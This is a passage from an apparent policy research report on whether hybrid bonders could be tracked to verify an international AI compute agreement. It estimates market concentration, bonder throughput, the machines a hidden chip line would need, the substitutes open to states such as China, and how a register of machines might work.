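ASML may enter this market too. Zhang and colleagues cite researchers at Inha University in South Korea, who analyzed ASML's patents and concluded that the company is probably building a W2W bonder based on TWINSCAN, its platform for lithography machines. Aligning whole wafers is close to what those machines already do.

An inventory of W2W bonders would therefore take more work than one of D2W bonders.

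### How the concentration compares with EUV and TC bonding

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares:

*HHI* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by summing the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If Besi has the only die-to-wafer (D2W) hybrid bonders in volume production, that market scores 10,000, the same as EUV lithography.

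Besi's position is much easier to challenge than ASML's, although their scores are the same. A hybrid bonder costs about $4 million, compared with well over $100 million for an EUV machine. It also builds on precise die placement, which other makers of assembly equipment can already do, whereas EUV depends on light sources and mirrors that took decades to develop. The table lists the companies outside China that could end Besi's monopoly.

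| Company | Home country | Progress with D2W hybrid bonders by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Besi | Netherlands | In volume production, with over 215 systems ordered |
| ASMPT | Singapore | Has shipped machines, but none known in volume production |
| SUSS | Germany | Offers a machine, but none known in volume production |
| Hanwha Semitech | South Korea | Has built machines for customers to try |
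| SEMES | South Korea | In development |
| Hanmi | South Korea | In development, with investment in a factory |
| ASML | Netherlands | Patents and reported design work, unconfirmed by ASML |

The D2W market could come to resemble the TC bonder market after these companies qualify their machines. Hanmi, ASMPT, SEMES, Hanwha Semitech and Besi all sell TC bonders, and Besi's TC Next had five customers by the end of 2025. Because most potential suppliers of hybrid bonders for HBM already make TC bonders, a switch to hybrid bonding would not necessarily leave inspectors with fewer companies to monitor. An agreement that required these firms to report both kinds of machine would need to add only a few companies to cover hybrid bonding.

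D2W hybrid bonders therefore have a tighter supply than TC bonders in 2026, but that may not be true when it matters most for HBM. Memory makers are unlikely to use hybrid bonding in large volumes before 2029, which gives Besi's competitors about three years to qualify a machine. Besi will probably have at least one competitor in volume production by then, because several companies are working towards it and their customers want a second source. If Besi kept 60% of the market, a second company took 20% and two others took 10% each, the HHI would fall to 4,200, and the market would still be very concentrated by ordinary standards.

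The HHI is only a rough guide to how well inspectors could track the machines, because the willingness of each supplier's government to require reporting matters more than whether there are one, two or four suppliers. If four suppliers all reported their deliveries, inspectors could build a nearly complete inventory of new machines. But if one refused, a state could buy from that company, and even a supplier with 10% of the market could provide enough machines for a hidden production line.

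The number of machines will also grow. If Besi kept taking orders at its 2026 rate of about seven a month, its total would rise by about 195 to about 410 by the end of 2028. An inventory started in 2026 would have to cover about half as many Besi machines as one started just before HBM production switched, and almost no machines in volume production from other makers.

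## How many hybrid bonders would a hidden production line need?

Between two and eleven die-to-wafer (D2W) hybrid bonders could stack the memory for 100,000 AI accelerators a year. Evidence on how fast existing machines run suggests the number is in the upper half of that range. Even eleven is a small number, so inspectors could lose track of only a few machines before a hidden line of this size became possible. The line would also need memory wafers, logic dies and final packaging, and a shortage of any of these could limit output before the number of bonders did.

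### From placements to accelerators

One bonder's yearly output depends on how many dies it places and how many dies each accelerator's memory contains. Suppose the bonder makes *p* placements an hour for *h* hours a year, each stack has *d* memory dies, each accelerator has *s* stacks, and a fraction *Y* of finished stacks works. The bonder can then supply memory for

*A* = (*p* × *h* × *Y*) / (*d* × *s*)

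accelerators a year. The estimate below uses these values.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Placements an hour (*p*) | 440 to 2,000 | One wafer an hour at the low end, Besi's rating at the high end |
| Working hours a year (*h*) | 6,132 | Assumption: the bonder runs 70% of the time |
| Memory dies per stack (*d*) | 16 | Assumption: 16-high stacks |
| Stacks per accelerator (*s*) | 8 | Assumption: as in AMD's MI300X |
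| Share of stacks that work (*Y*) | 44% or 85% | Bond yields of 95% or 99% |
| Losses in final packaging | None | Assumption, and an optimistic one |

Each accelerator needs 16 × 8 = 128 placements. Besi specifies 2,000 placements an hour for its bonder, so one machine could serve about 96,000 accelerators a year before any losses.

The low case assumes one wafer an hour, which Zhang and colleagues give as the upper limit in current applications. Samsung's HBM4 base die measures 11 by 12.8 millimetres (Tom's Hardware, *Hot Chips 2026*, 2026), so about 440 fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. If adding one layer to every stack on the wafer takes an hour, the bonder makes 440 placements an hour, enough for about 21,000 accelerators a year. This is an extrapolation, because the limit of one wafer an hour comes from logic chips and nobody yet stacks HBM this way in volume.

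The next table adds the losses from failed stacks and includes the 1,600 placements an hour that Applied Materials and Besi cite for Kinex.

| Placements an hour | Accelerators per bonder-year, before losses | With 85% of stacks working | With 44% of stacks working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 21,000 | 18,000 | 9,300 |
| 1,600 | 77,000 | 65,000 | 34,000 |
| 2,000 | 96,000 | 82,000 | 42,000 |

To achieve these results, the plant has to test its stacks before mounting them on accelerators. If it mounted them untested, only about 27% of accelerators would have the eight working stacks they need, even if 85% of stacks worked.

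Turning the formula around gives the number of bonders for a chosen output, rounded up to whole machines.

| Hidden accelerators a year | 440 an hour, 44% yield | 440 an hour, 85% yield | 2,000 an hour, 85% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 108 | 56 | 13 |

### Which speed fits the reported fleets

Samsung's planned line at Pyeongtaek, with about 50 D2W bonders, offers a way to check the estimate. TrendForce's account of the line gives no target for HBM output, but we can use the formula to estimate how many memory wafers the line would use if it made only HBM. Fifty bonders would use the dies from about 116,000 wafers a month at 2,000 placements an hour each, or about 26,000 wafers at 440.

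For comparison, TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026) puts SK hynix's total DRAM capacity, including ordinary memory, at around 550,000 wafers a month. SK hynix's new M15X plant starts with 40,000 a month. The lower figure is more plausible because Samsung sells about a third as much HBM as SK hynix and is unlikely to plan a first hybrid bonding line that could use a fifth of SK hynix's DRAM output.

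Even 26,000 wafers a month is probably more than the line will handle in its early years. Samsung does not expect large-scale production until 2029 or 2030, so the bonders will first spend much of their time on development, test runs for customers and repeats of failed runs. The line will also make logic products. New machines usually run slowly at first, while engineers work out how fast they can run them without lowering yield.

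Logic plants provide a more direct check, because their bonders are already used in production. Besi (2026) reported 30 bonders on integrated lines at an unnamed logic customer by the end of 2025. At one wafer an hour for 70% of the time, those machines would process about 15,300 wafers a month. The customer may well be TSMC. Tom's Hardware cites analysts who estimated that TSMC's SoIC capacity was roughly doubling each year from a few thousand wafers a month in 2024. That suggests perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, or 40–65% of the calculated figure.

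The gap may exist because a finished wafer can go through the die bonders more than once. For AMD's stacked cache, Patel and colleagues counted five bonding steps per chip, including two to attach blank pieces of silicon. TSMC may also own bonders outside these lines, which would make the real output per machine even lower.

A forecast from the Korean press also fits slow machines better than fast ones. According to TrendForce's *Hybrid Bonder Market Could Hit $2B by 2028* (2025), the market could reach 2.8 trillion won if half of all HBM used hybrid bonding, with each bonder costing about 4 billion won. That works out to 700 bonders. If 85% of stacks work, 700 bonders running at the rated speed could supply 57 million accelerators a year, nearly three times the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. At 440 placements an hour, they could supply about 13 million.

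This is weak evidence because it is unclear whether the forecast's 2.8 trillion won means one year's sales or the total, and whether it includes bonders for logic. The forecast's adoption date also now looks much too early. Still, all three comparisons agree in direction, and 9,000 to 18,000 accelerators per bonder-year is a better planning figure than any based on Besi's rating.

### What moves the answer most

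Among the assumptions in the estimate, bonding speed affects output the most. Raising it from 440 to 2,000 placements an hour multiplies output by 4.5. Raising the share of stacks that work from 44% to 85% nearly doubles output, and running the bonder 90% of the time instead of 50% multiplies it by 1.8.

Speed is also the assumption most likely to change. Quartr's *BE Semiconductor Industries (BESI) Investor presentation summary* (2026) lists a target of more than 5,000 units an hour on Besi's roadmap. A machine that sustained 5,000 in production could do the bonding for about 240,000 accelerators a year before losses, eleven times as many as in the low case. If an agreement set a limit in 2026 on how many machines could be missing, the parties would have to revise it as new models came out.

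A state can also equip more accelerators with the same bonders by putting less memory in each one. Four 8-high stacks need only 32 placements, so the same bonder could serve four times as many accelerators, each with a quarter of the memory if the dies are the same. Counting accelerators therefore overstates such a line's productivity. Inspectors might do better to count memory dies. One bonder could place between 2.7 million and 12.3 million of them a year.

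Hybrid bonders that stack logic can serve more accelerators than those that stack memory, because an accelerator's processor has fewer dies than its memory. AMD's MI455X has eight compute dies on two base dies. If each base die measures 800 square millimetres, a wafer holds enough for about 32 accelerators. At one wafer an hour, a bonder could serve about 200,000 accelerators a year before losses, or 100,000 if each wafer had to go through the bonder twice. The calculation for logic is more relevant today than the one for memory, because all D2W hybrid bonders in volume production work on logic.

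A wafer-to-wafer (W2W) bonder can also be faster than a slow D2W machine, because it adds a layer to every stack on the wafer in one step. At 20 minutes a bond, it would bond enough stacks for about 63,000 accelerators a year before losses, or about 23,000 at the 36% stack yield given earlier for untested dies.

### The same sum for TC bonders

Thermocompression (TC) bonders, which now make most HBM, have published speeds similar to what hybrid bonders achieve in practice. An older SemiAnalysis article gives an advanced TC bonder's speed as 500 to 1,000 dies an hour and its price as about $1.25 million. The semiconductor.directory entry *Datacon 8800 TC advanced* lists up to 1,000 dies an hour for that Besi model. Under the same assumptions as before, one TC bonder would serve between 24,000 and 48,000 accelerators a year before losses.

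| Machine | Placements an hour | Machines for 1 million accelerators a year, before losses |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid bonder, observed limit | 440 | 48 |
| Hybrid bonder, rated | 2,000 | 11 |
| TC bonder, low published speed | 500 | 42 |
| TC bonder, high published speed | 1,000 | 21 |

At the speeds seen so far, hybrid bonding would slightly raise the number of machines a hidden line needs. It would lower the number only if hybrid bonders ran much closer to their rated speed. Hybrid bonds also tolerate much less dirt and misalignment, so yields would be lower, at least at first, and the line would need more machines to make up for it.

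The comparison may overstate the speed of TC bonders, since their published speeds were not measured on an HBM line. Bonding each layer's die with heat and pressure takes time, and taller stacks need more care. SK hynix's MR-MUF process avoids much of that work. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) calls it far more productive than completing each joint in turn. A hidden line that copied MR-MUF would probably need fewer bonders than the table shows.

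The fleet of TC bonders is also much larger than that of hybrid bonders. Hanmi alone planned to raise the capacity of one factory from 264 TC bonders a year to 420, according to TrendForce. Micron reportedly ordered around 50 TC bonders from Hanmi in early 2025, after buying dozens the year before. Besi had taken orders for just over 215 hybrid bonders in total by October 2026. Ten missing machines would be about 5% of today's hybrid bonders, but a much smaller share of the TC bonders in use.

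### How many missing machines would matter

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets its threshold at sixteen H100s. A single hybrid bonder making 440 placements an hour could stack the memory for sixteen accelerators in about eleven working hours, even with more than half its stacks failing, so every working bonder matters under that threshold.

Even under a looser standard, a census could miss only a few machines. About 200 hybrid bonders have been delivered, so a census that missed 1% would miss two. Those two could support 19,000 to 36,000 accelerators a year in the low case, and about 163,000 at the rated speed with good yields. A census that missed 5% would miss ten, enough for 93,000 to 180,000 accelerators a year even in the low case.

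Public figures are far too inaccurate to show whether enough machines for a hidden production line are missing. Quartr's summary lists more than 150 systems as "installed", but Besi's own release gives the same number as cumulative orders. The estimate of 150 to 200 delivered machines spans a range of 50, which is as many as Samsung plans for its whole line. Inspectors would need a list of individual machines, with serial numbers and locations.

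They would also need the list to cover machines outside factories, because a bonder in a research laboratory can place dies as fast as the same model in a chip plant. Besi demonstrates its hybrid bonder on live machines in Singapore and Radfeld, Austria, where customers can have samples made. Besi's records would also not be enough if Samsung used other suppliers at Pyeongtaek. Samsung has reportedly asked its subsidiary SEMES to supply bonders for the line, and industry sources cited by TrendForce believe the SEMES machine has passed Samsung's qualification.

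Checking only a sample of the registered bonders would save little work. If two of 200 had disappeared from their declared sites, inspectors picking machines at random would have to check 155 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, so they might as well check all 200. Sampling also cannot reveal a machine that was never registered.

### What else the line would need

The formula gives the maximum output that a set of bonders could support, but a hidden line may produce far less because it lacks other inputs. Memory wafers are the largest of these inputs by volume. To make 100,000 accelerators a year with 85% of stacks working, a line would need nearly 3,000 memory wafers a month, even if every die on them were good. With 44% of stacks working, it would need about 5,500.

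That is between 0.5% and 1% of SK hynix's DRAM capacity. A state without a memory industry would have to build a substantial plant to make that many wafers, and the plant would be far harder to hide than a few bonders. A state with a large memory maker could instead divert wafers from existing production, and the missing share might be within the normal variation in a plant's yield.

Ordinary DRAM wafers would not be enough, however, because the dies in a stack need through-silicon vias. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel and colleagues call the tools for making these vias the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM. They also think memory makers lose more to poor yield when making the wafers than when stacking the dies. If so, a government that acquired extra bonders might have too few good dies to bond.

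The memory limit may be loosening for China. The same article reported in August 2025 that CXMT, the country's leading DRAM maker, had stockpiled tools, and forecast that it would match Micron's capacity for making these vias by the end of that year. But CXMT was then preparing to mass-produce 8-high HBM2, which was several generations behind the leaders. Huawei's own partners could make HBM only on a research scale.

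The line would need far fewer logic wafers than memory wafers. Making the same 100,000 accelerators a year, each with two compute dies of 800 square millimetres, would take about 260 logic wafers a month, or twice that if half the dies failed. But those wafers have to come from an advanced logic plant, which a state would probably find harder to obtain than six hybrid bonders costing about $26 million in total.

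Final packaging takes few placements, since each accelerator has only eight finished stacks and a few other dies, but it needs interposers. Many interposers also contain through-silicon vias, and Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that slow via-making was limiting both HBM and TSMC's CoWoS packaging. A state short of via-making tools would have to divide them between memory and interposers, or use a packaging design without silicon interposers.

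## Could a state make AI chips without the tracked bonders?

A state with its own logic and memory plants could make AI chips in 2026 without any die-to-wafer (D2W) hybrid bonders, and probably still could after the leading memory makers switch to them. It could keep using microbumps, bond whole wafers instead of single dies, or buy bonders from a domestic toolmaker. Microbumps are the biggest problem for the proposed checkpoint because they already work well enough for the most powerful accelerators on sale.

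### How good microbump memory is

Neither HBM3E nor HBM4 needs hybrid bonding, and HBM4E probably won't either. An HBM3E stack can move up to 1.23 terabytes (TB) of data a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. It holds 24 gigabytes (GB) with eight dies or 36 GB with twelve. HBM4 has twice as many connections and reaches about 2 TB a second when each runs at 8 gigabits a second, the speed in JEDEC's standard. A stack of sixteen dies of the same capacity would hold 48 GB.

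Samsung wants HBM5 to double the performance of HBM4E. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* puts this at about 4 TB a second per stack in 2028 or 2029, based on 2 TB a second for HBM4E. But the same article gives an expected HBM4E speed of 12 gigabits a second on each of 2,048 connections, which is 3.1 TB a second per stack and would put HBM5 at 6.1 TB a second. The table uses both figures for HBM5.

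| Memory | Bandwidth per stack (TB a second) | Bandwidth of eight stacks (TB a second) | Share of HBM5's bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 1.2 | 9.8 | 20–31% |
| HBM4 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 33–51% |
| HBM4E | 3.1 | 24.6 | 50–77% |
| HBM5 (target) | 4.0–6.1 | 32–49 | 100% |

An accelerator that kept HBM4E while its competitors moved to HBM5 would therefore have a quarter to a half less memory bandwidth than they did. SK hynix and Samsung have delivered HBM4E samples that run at up to 16 gigabits a second per connection, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. The gap could be smaller at that speed, because a stack would reach 4.1 TB a second, which matches the lower figure for HBM5. If the first HBM5 stacks also use microbumps, a state without hybrid bonders would lose no bandwidth at first.

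The loss of capacity is smaller. If HBM5 stacks have twenty dies and microbump stacks stop at sixteen, the microbump stacks hold 20% less, assuming dies of equal capacity.

How much the accelerator slows down depends on its task. To generate each token of text, a processor has to read the model's weights and its stored record of the conversation from memory. Reading 200 GB would take about 20 milliseconds with eight HBM3E stacks, 8 milliseconds with eight HBM4E stacks and 4 milliseconds with eight of the faster HBM5 stacks. Patel and colleagues explain that this reading usually limits how fast a model can generate text, whereas processor speed more often limits training. A state that only wanted to train a model on existing text would therefore lose less than the table suggests. But developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate a great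 deal of text, and slow memory would delay that step.

Designers can partly make up for slower memory by adding stacks, but they have limited room because the stacks have to sit along two edges of the processor while the other two carry its other connections. Some commercial buyers already accept shorter stacks. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that SK hynix, on its third-quarter 2026 earnings call, described lowering the height as a way to get more stacks from the same capacity.

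Some AI chips use no HBM. The same article mentions some that run models using LPDDR5X memory, which is common in phones. The fastest version made by the Chinese DRAM maker CXMT would provide about 85 GB a second through a 64-bit interface, so matching one HBM3E stack would take fourteen such interfaces. LPDDR5X might be enough for running a small model, but Tom's Hardware considers HBM necessary for accelerators powerful enough for training.

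### When a new method becomes a chokepoint

Hybrid bonding becomes a chokepoint only when microbumps can no longer meet a chipmaker's needs. A company may have to adopt hybrid bonding to beat competitors, even though microbumps work as well as ever. But a state that breaks an AI agreement only has to exceed the agreement's limits, which do not rise when commercial chips improve, so microbumps may be enough for it.

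Chips with microbump memory could easily reach the limits in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. An H100, the draft's unit of computing power, has 80 GB of memory with a bandwidth of about 3 TB a second. An accelerator with eight 12-high HBM3E stacks would have more than three times as much of both. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations for a training run in 29 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the same chips about four months.

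Scher and colleagues point out that better training methods keep making models more capable for a given amount of computing power, so a set of old accelerators becomes more useful to a hidden project over time.

The checkpoint would be more useful if the main worry were that a state would keep up with the best commercial systems. Patel and colleagues describe how developers enlarge their models to fill each new generation of memory, so a state limited to HBM3E could eventually find the leading models slow and expensive to run. But an agreement that stopped frontier training would also stop most of this growth in model size, and a hidden project could design its models to suit the chips it had.

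Lithography offers a precedent for how long an old method can last. China has been unable to import EUV machines since 2019, according to Inside Retail's *Why Huawei is betting on speed over shrinking transistors*. CXMT makes its newest memory with older machines and quadruple patterning, which builds up a fine pattern through repeated processing steps. This is harder than using EUV, but CXMT's share of global DRAM revenue still rose from 5% to 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Microbumps would be an easier fallback than quadruple patterning, since SK hynix and its rivals already know how to make 16-high stacks with them.

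A state could no longer substitute microbumps for hybrid bonding if it could not obtain or maintain thermocompression (TC) bonders. Patel and colleagues recount a dispute in 2025 in which Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's plants. They estimate that without service, within months or even weeks, SK hynix would have been unable to ship its main products. That suggests a state could not rely indefinitely on imported bonders without its own engineers and spare parts. But this limit would come from controlling TC bonders, and a register of hybrid bonders would not contribute to it.

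Likewise, a state does not need hybrid bonders to stack the processor's logic dies as long as a design like Nvidia's Rubin is good enough.

### Bonding whole wafers

Wafer-to-wafer (W2W) bonding could provide the short, dense connections of hybrid bonding without a D2W machine. A plant would join two memory wafers, grind one thin enough to expose the copper-filled shafts inside it, and bond the next wafer on top. W2W bonders are more common than D2W bonders, so a state is more likely to have one.

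The drawback is that untested dies add their own failures to those of the bonds. If a fraction *g* of the dies work and each bond succeeds with probability *y*, a stack with *n* memory dies and a base die works with probability

*Y* = *g*ⁿ⁺¹ × *y*ⁿ

The next table assumes that 99% of bonds succeed.

| Memory dies in the stack | Stacks that work if the plant tests dies first | Untested dies, 95% good | Untested dies, 90% good |
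|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 74% | 57% |
| 8 | 92% | 58% | 36% |
| 12 | 89% | 46% | 23% |
| 16 | 85% | 36% | 14% |

The loss is tolerable in short stacks but becomes severe as they get taller. If 90% of dies were good, a plant using W2W bonding would need about 113 memory dies for each working 16-high stack, compared with about 21 if it tested the dies first and bonded only the good ones. For a 4-high stack, it would need 7 dies with W2W bonding and 5 if it tested them first.

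A plant could avoid most of this waste by using W2W bonding only to make pairs of dies, then testing the pairs and stacking eight good ones with microbumps. Memory makers are already exploring this combination. If 99% of the microbump layers also succeeded, each working 16-high stack would take about 22 dies, almost as few as with D2W. But half the layers would be microbumps, so the stack would be only slightly shorter than an ordinary one, and its connections could not be much closer together. W2W bonding is therefore a practical substitute for D2W in stacks of two to four dies. For 16-high stacks, a state would probably do better to keep using microbumps throughout.

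### What China has in production

The evidence of domestic substitutes is greatest for China, whose experience with W2W bonding is well established. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest flash maker, has mass-produced bonded flash for years using a design it calls Xtacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production*.

YMTC's two plants in Wuhan can together process about 200,000 wafers a month. At about 1,700 bonds per machine per month, they would need around 115 W2W bonders if the 200,000 are bonded pairs, or about 60 if they are individual wafers. Even if its machines are faster, YMTC alone probably owns dozens of W2W hybrid bonders.

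In February 2025, Samsung licensed YMTC's bonding patents. This is good evidence that YMTC's technology is valuable, since Samsung makes flash memory itself and had strong reasons to avoid paying a competitor. For an AI agreement, the patents matter mainly as a sign of expertise, because a state running a secret production line would hardly worry about infringing them.

Expertise in flash does not transfer directly to HBM. YMTC bonds two wafers, not sixteen, and it does not yet mass-produce the DRAM that HBM requires. In late 2026 it was running about 5,000 wafers of DRAM a month for research and testing. DigiTimes reported in September 2025 that YMTC was exploring a partnership with CXMT to combine their skills, but no joint HBM product had appeared by November 2026.

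### Huawei's stacked processors

Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI accelerators, wants to use W2W bonding to improve processors that it cannot make on the newest equipment. The head of its chip business, He Tingbo, presented the plan in May 2026 as the "Tau scaling law", which measures progress by how quickly signals travel rather than by transistor size. The plan's main technique, LogicFolding, spreads a processor's circuits over two bonded layers so that some long horizontal wires become short vertical ones.

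Huawei's first example is a phone chip, Kirin 2026. *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (ZeR0, 2026) contains a Chinese text of He's paper, which gives a bonding pitch of 1.5 microns, a quarter of the tightest pitch TSMC now offers for its die-to-wafer process. According to the paper, stacking raised the density from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre without a new manufacturing process. At equal performance, the main processor core used 41% less power. Huawei expects later chips to have three, four or more layers.

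These are Huawei's own measurements. Evertiq's *Huawei proposes Tau Scaling Law as successor to Moore's Law* (2026) notes that nobody has independently validated the scaling law, and a search found no outside teardown of the chip. Huawei also says it has mass-produced 381 chips based on the law since 2020, but Kirin 2026 is the first to use LogicFolding, so that total provides little evidence about bonding.

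Success in a phone would also be limited evidence that folding works in AI accelerators. He writes that the designers deliberately avoided folding the circuits that use the most power, and accelerators consist largely of such circuits. *何庭波再次更新韬定律论文* (李娜, 2026) describes a follow-up paper in which Huawei reported that one folded signal processor used 25% less power but took up 40% less area, so its heat per unit of area rose by 24%. Huawei says its next version fixes this. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein still regard overheating, yield and cost as obstacles, according to Inside Retail.

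Other Chinese researchers have proposed bonding memory directly to processors made on an older, 14-nanometre process. In its review of hybrid bonding, Tom's Hardware found no Chinese foundry that had demonstrated mass production of such a combination.

### China's progress in HBM

CXMT has the most advanced known HBM production programme of any Chinese company. It has supplied HBM3 samples to Huawei and HBM3E samples to several AI chip designers. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October 2026, reports a yield of 20–30% for CXMT's HBM3E, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. CXMT still planned to begin limited production within two months.

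That decision supports the assumption that a government trying to evade an agreement would tolerate bad yields. CXMT is willing to throw away most of its HBM3E because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory elsewhere, even though it is a commercial company that answers to shareholders. But limited production is still some way short of mass production. CXMT had hoped to mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026, and in April ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that the company was still ordering only enough materials for samples.

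Accounts differ on whether CXMT uses hybrid bonding. ZDNet Korea reports that CXMT's HBM3 uses MR-MUF, the same microbump method as SK hynix. A Russian article, *Китай догоняет гигантов памяти NAND и DRAM без EUV-литографии* (2026), says CXMT is drawing on YMTC's Xtacking and copper-to-copper bonding to speed up its HBM work. Both could be true if CXMT makes its current stacks with microbumps and is studying hybrid bonding for later ones. ZDNet Korea is more specific about the product and closer to the companies' suppliers, so the microbump account is better supported for now. If it is right, China's most advanced known HBM programme would not appear in a register of hybrid bonders.

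CXMT is also building a packaging plant for HBM in Shanghai, which Tom's Hardware expects to be ready by the end of 2026 with a capacity of about 30,000 units a month. If a unit is one finished stack, the plant could supply 45,000 eight-stack accelerators a year. This seems low for a plant that costs at least $2.5 billion, so the units may be wafers.

Huawei has not said who makes the HBM in its Atlas 350, a card it launched in March 2026 with 112 GB of the memory. Huawei says it designed the memory itself. XMC, a chip manufacturer in Wuhan, began building an HBM line in 2024, but no one has confirmed that it is producing anything. Inspectors checking a Chinese declaration would need to trace Huawei's memory, since it could come from an unannounced line, a foreign supplier or a stockpile.

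### China's own bonders

Chinese toolmakers are entering the D2W market too. In October 2026, Naura, one of the country's largest chip equipment makers, agreed to buy the hybrid bonding start-up Nuohe Jianwei for about $61 million. Yicai Global's *China's Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* reports that the start-up has repeat orders and is testing its machines with leading customers, but has not reached mass production. The start-up lost about $4.5 million in 2025.

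Naura already has a D2W bonder, the Qomola HPD30, which it launched in March. According to the company, a customer has finished verifying the machine and Naura has received volume orders. If so, Naura may be ahead of some of Besi's Korean challengers, and Besi may not remain the only supplier of D2W bonders in volume production for long. But Naura has not named the customer, and orders do not show how fast or accurately the machines work in a plant. Like the Korean machines, Naura's may be accurate enough for HBM without matching Besi's best, especially since memory makers are considering wider spacing between pads, according to Patel and colleagues.

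Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, links these purchases to US export controls. Analysts told DigiTimes that stacking chips more densely is one of the few ways Chinese firms can still narrow the performance gap. Controls on other equipment have therefore given China a reason to develop the machines that an agreement might track.

| Product or machine | Bonding method | Status in autumn 2026 |
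|---|---|---|
| YMTC flash memory | W2W hybrid | In volume production |
| Huawei Kirin 2026 | W2W hybrid | Huawei reports production; no independent teardown found |
| CXMT HBM3 | Microbumps (MR-MUF) | Sampled |
| CXMT HBM3E | Not confirmed | Sampled, with limited production planned |
| YMTC–CXMT partnership on HBM | Possibly W2W hybrid | Reported, no product known |
| XMC's HBM line | Not confirmed | Under construction |
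| Naura HPD30 | D2W hybrid bonder | Volume orders, according to Naura |
| Nuohe Jianwei's bonder | D2W hybrid bonder | In customer testing |

### What a substitute would cost

A worse bonding method would still reduce what a hidden line can produce. Suppose 90% of the memory dies were good. A line making 100,000 accelerators a year, each with eight 16-high stacks, would use about 3,200 memory wafers a month if it tested the dies before bonding. With W2W bonding and untested dies, it would use about 17,000. One of CXMT's existing plants can process about 100,000 wafers a month, so the line would take 17% of that plant's capacity instead of 3%. A state would find it much harder to pass off a loss that large as normal variation in yield.

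A state would lose less by staying with microbumps. If it used HBM4E in place of HBM5, it would need up to twice as many accelerators, each with its own processors and interposer, for the same total bandwidth, and perhaps twice the electricity. That would make a project the size of a commercial data centre more likely to be discovered, but the extra buildings and power would be easy to miss in a project with a few thousand accelerators.

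China's current HBM shortage shows that memory can restrict AI chip production. The Standard reports that Huawei and three other chip designers raised their prices by 20–50% as memory costs complicated their plans to expand, and that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. But the shortage comes from US controls on HBM and CXMT's difficulty in making it, and almost all of this memory uses microbumps rather than hybrid bonding. The shortage therefore supports monitoring memory production in general, but it is only weak evidence for singling out hybrid bonders.

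Domestic toolmakers are less of a problem if the agreement covers them. An agreement with China as a leading member could require China to declare every site where Naura builds bonders and every plant that receives one. Inspectors could then visit both kinds of site and compare the number of machines built with the number installed.

As with SEMES in South Korea, these records would be less independent than Besi's, because the supplier, the buyer and the authorities that oversee them would all be in the state under inspection. Naura is a listed company, so its published accounts offer a limited check, but they would not identify individual machines. Inspectors would need regular access to its assembly halls and to records of the precision parts used in each bonder. Their work would be easier if they began soon, because Naura launched its first D2W bonder only in March 2026 and has probably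 delivered few.

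## Would hybrid bonders be easier to monitor than the bonders used now?

Die-to-wafer (D2W) hybrid bonders would be easier to monitor than thermocompression (TC) bonders, because far fewer exist and one company built nearly all of those used in production. Most of this advantage exists because the fleet is small and young, which will change as memory makers and new suppliers enter the market. To tell whether a machine had gone missing, inspectors would need records from suppliers, owners and governments, who share few of them with any outside body today.

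### What governments already record

A search of US and Dutch export rules found no entry that names hybrid bonders. The closest entry is in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the US list of goods that may need an export licence. That entry covers die bonders accurate to within 10 microns and designed for "hybrid integrated circuits", where "hybrid" describes the circuit, not the bonding method. It requires a licence for only a few destinations. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) concerns deep ultraviolet lithography, and its *Klever* (2025) added some measuring and inspection tools. Governments learn from licence applications who is buying a machine and where it will go, but most sales of hybrid bonders probably leave only a customs declaration and the supplier's own files.

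### How a register would work

Scher and Thiergart propose first locating AI chips through owners' reports and physical inspections, then monitoring them, for example with security cameras. Inspectors could do the same with bonders, which should be easier to track than chips because they are too large to carry out of a plant by hand.

The parties would have to agree on what counts as a hybrid bonder before anyone could report one. Export rules often define equipment by technical thresholds, as CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* explains for the Dutch list, and placement accuracy is an obvious candidate. But the 10-micron threshold in the US entry would also cover many ordinary die bonders. Besi estimates that 60% of its 2025 revenue came from equipment for devices that need accuracy finer than 7 microns.

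A limit of 1 micron would still include some TC bonders, because Besi gives that figure for wafer-level assembly in general, which includes one form of TC bonding. A limit of 0.2 microns would include Besi's hybrid bonders but might exclude a cheaper machine that is good enough for memory. It would be safer to define the machine by its function, as one that can place dies on a wafer for bonding without solder, and to register borderline cases too.

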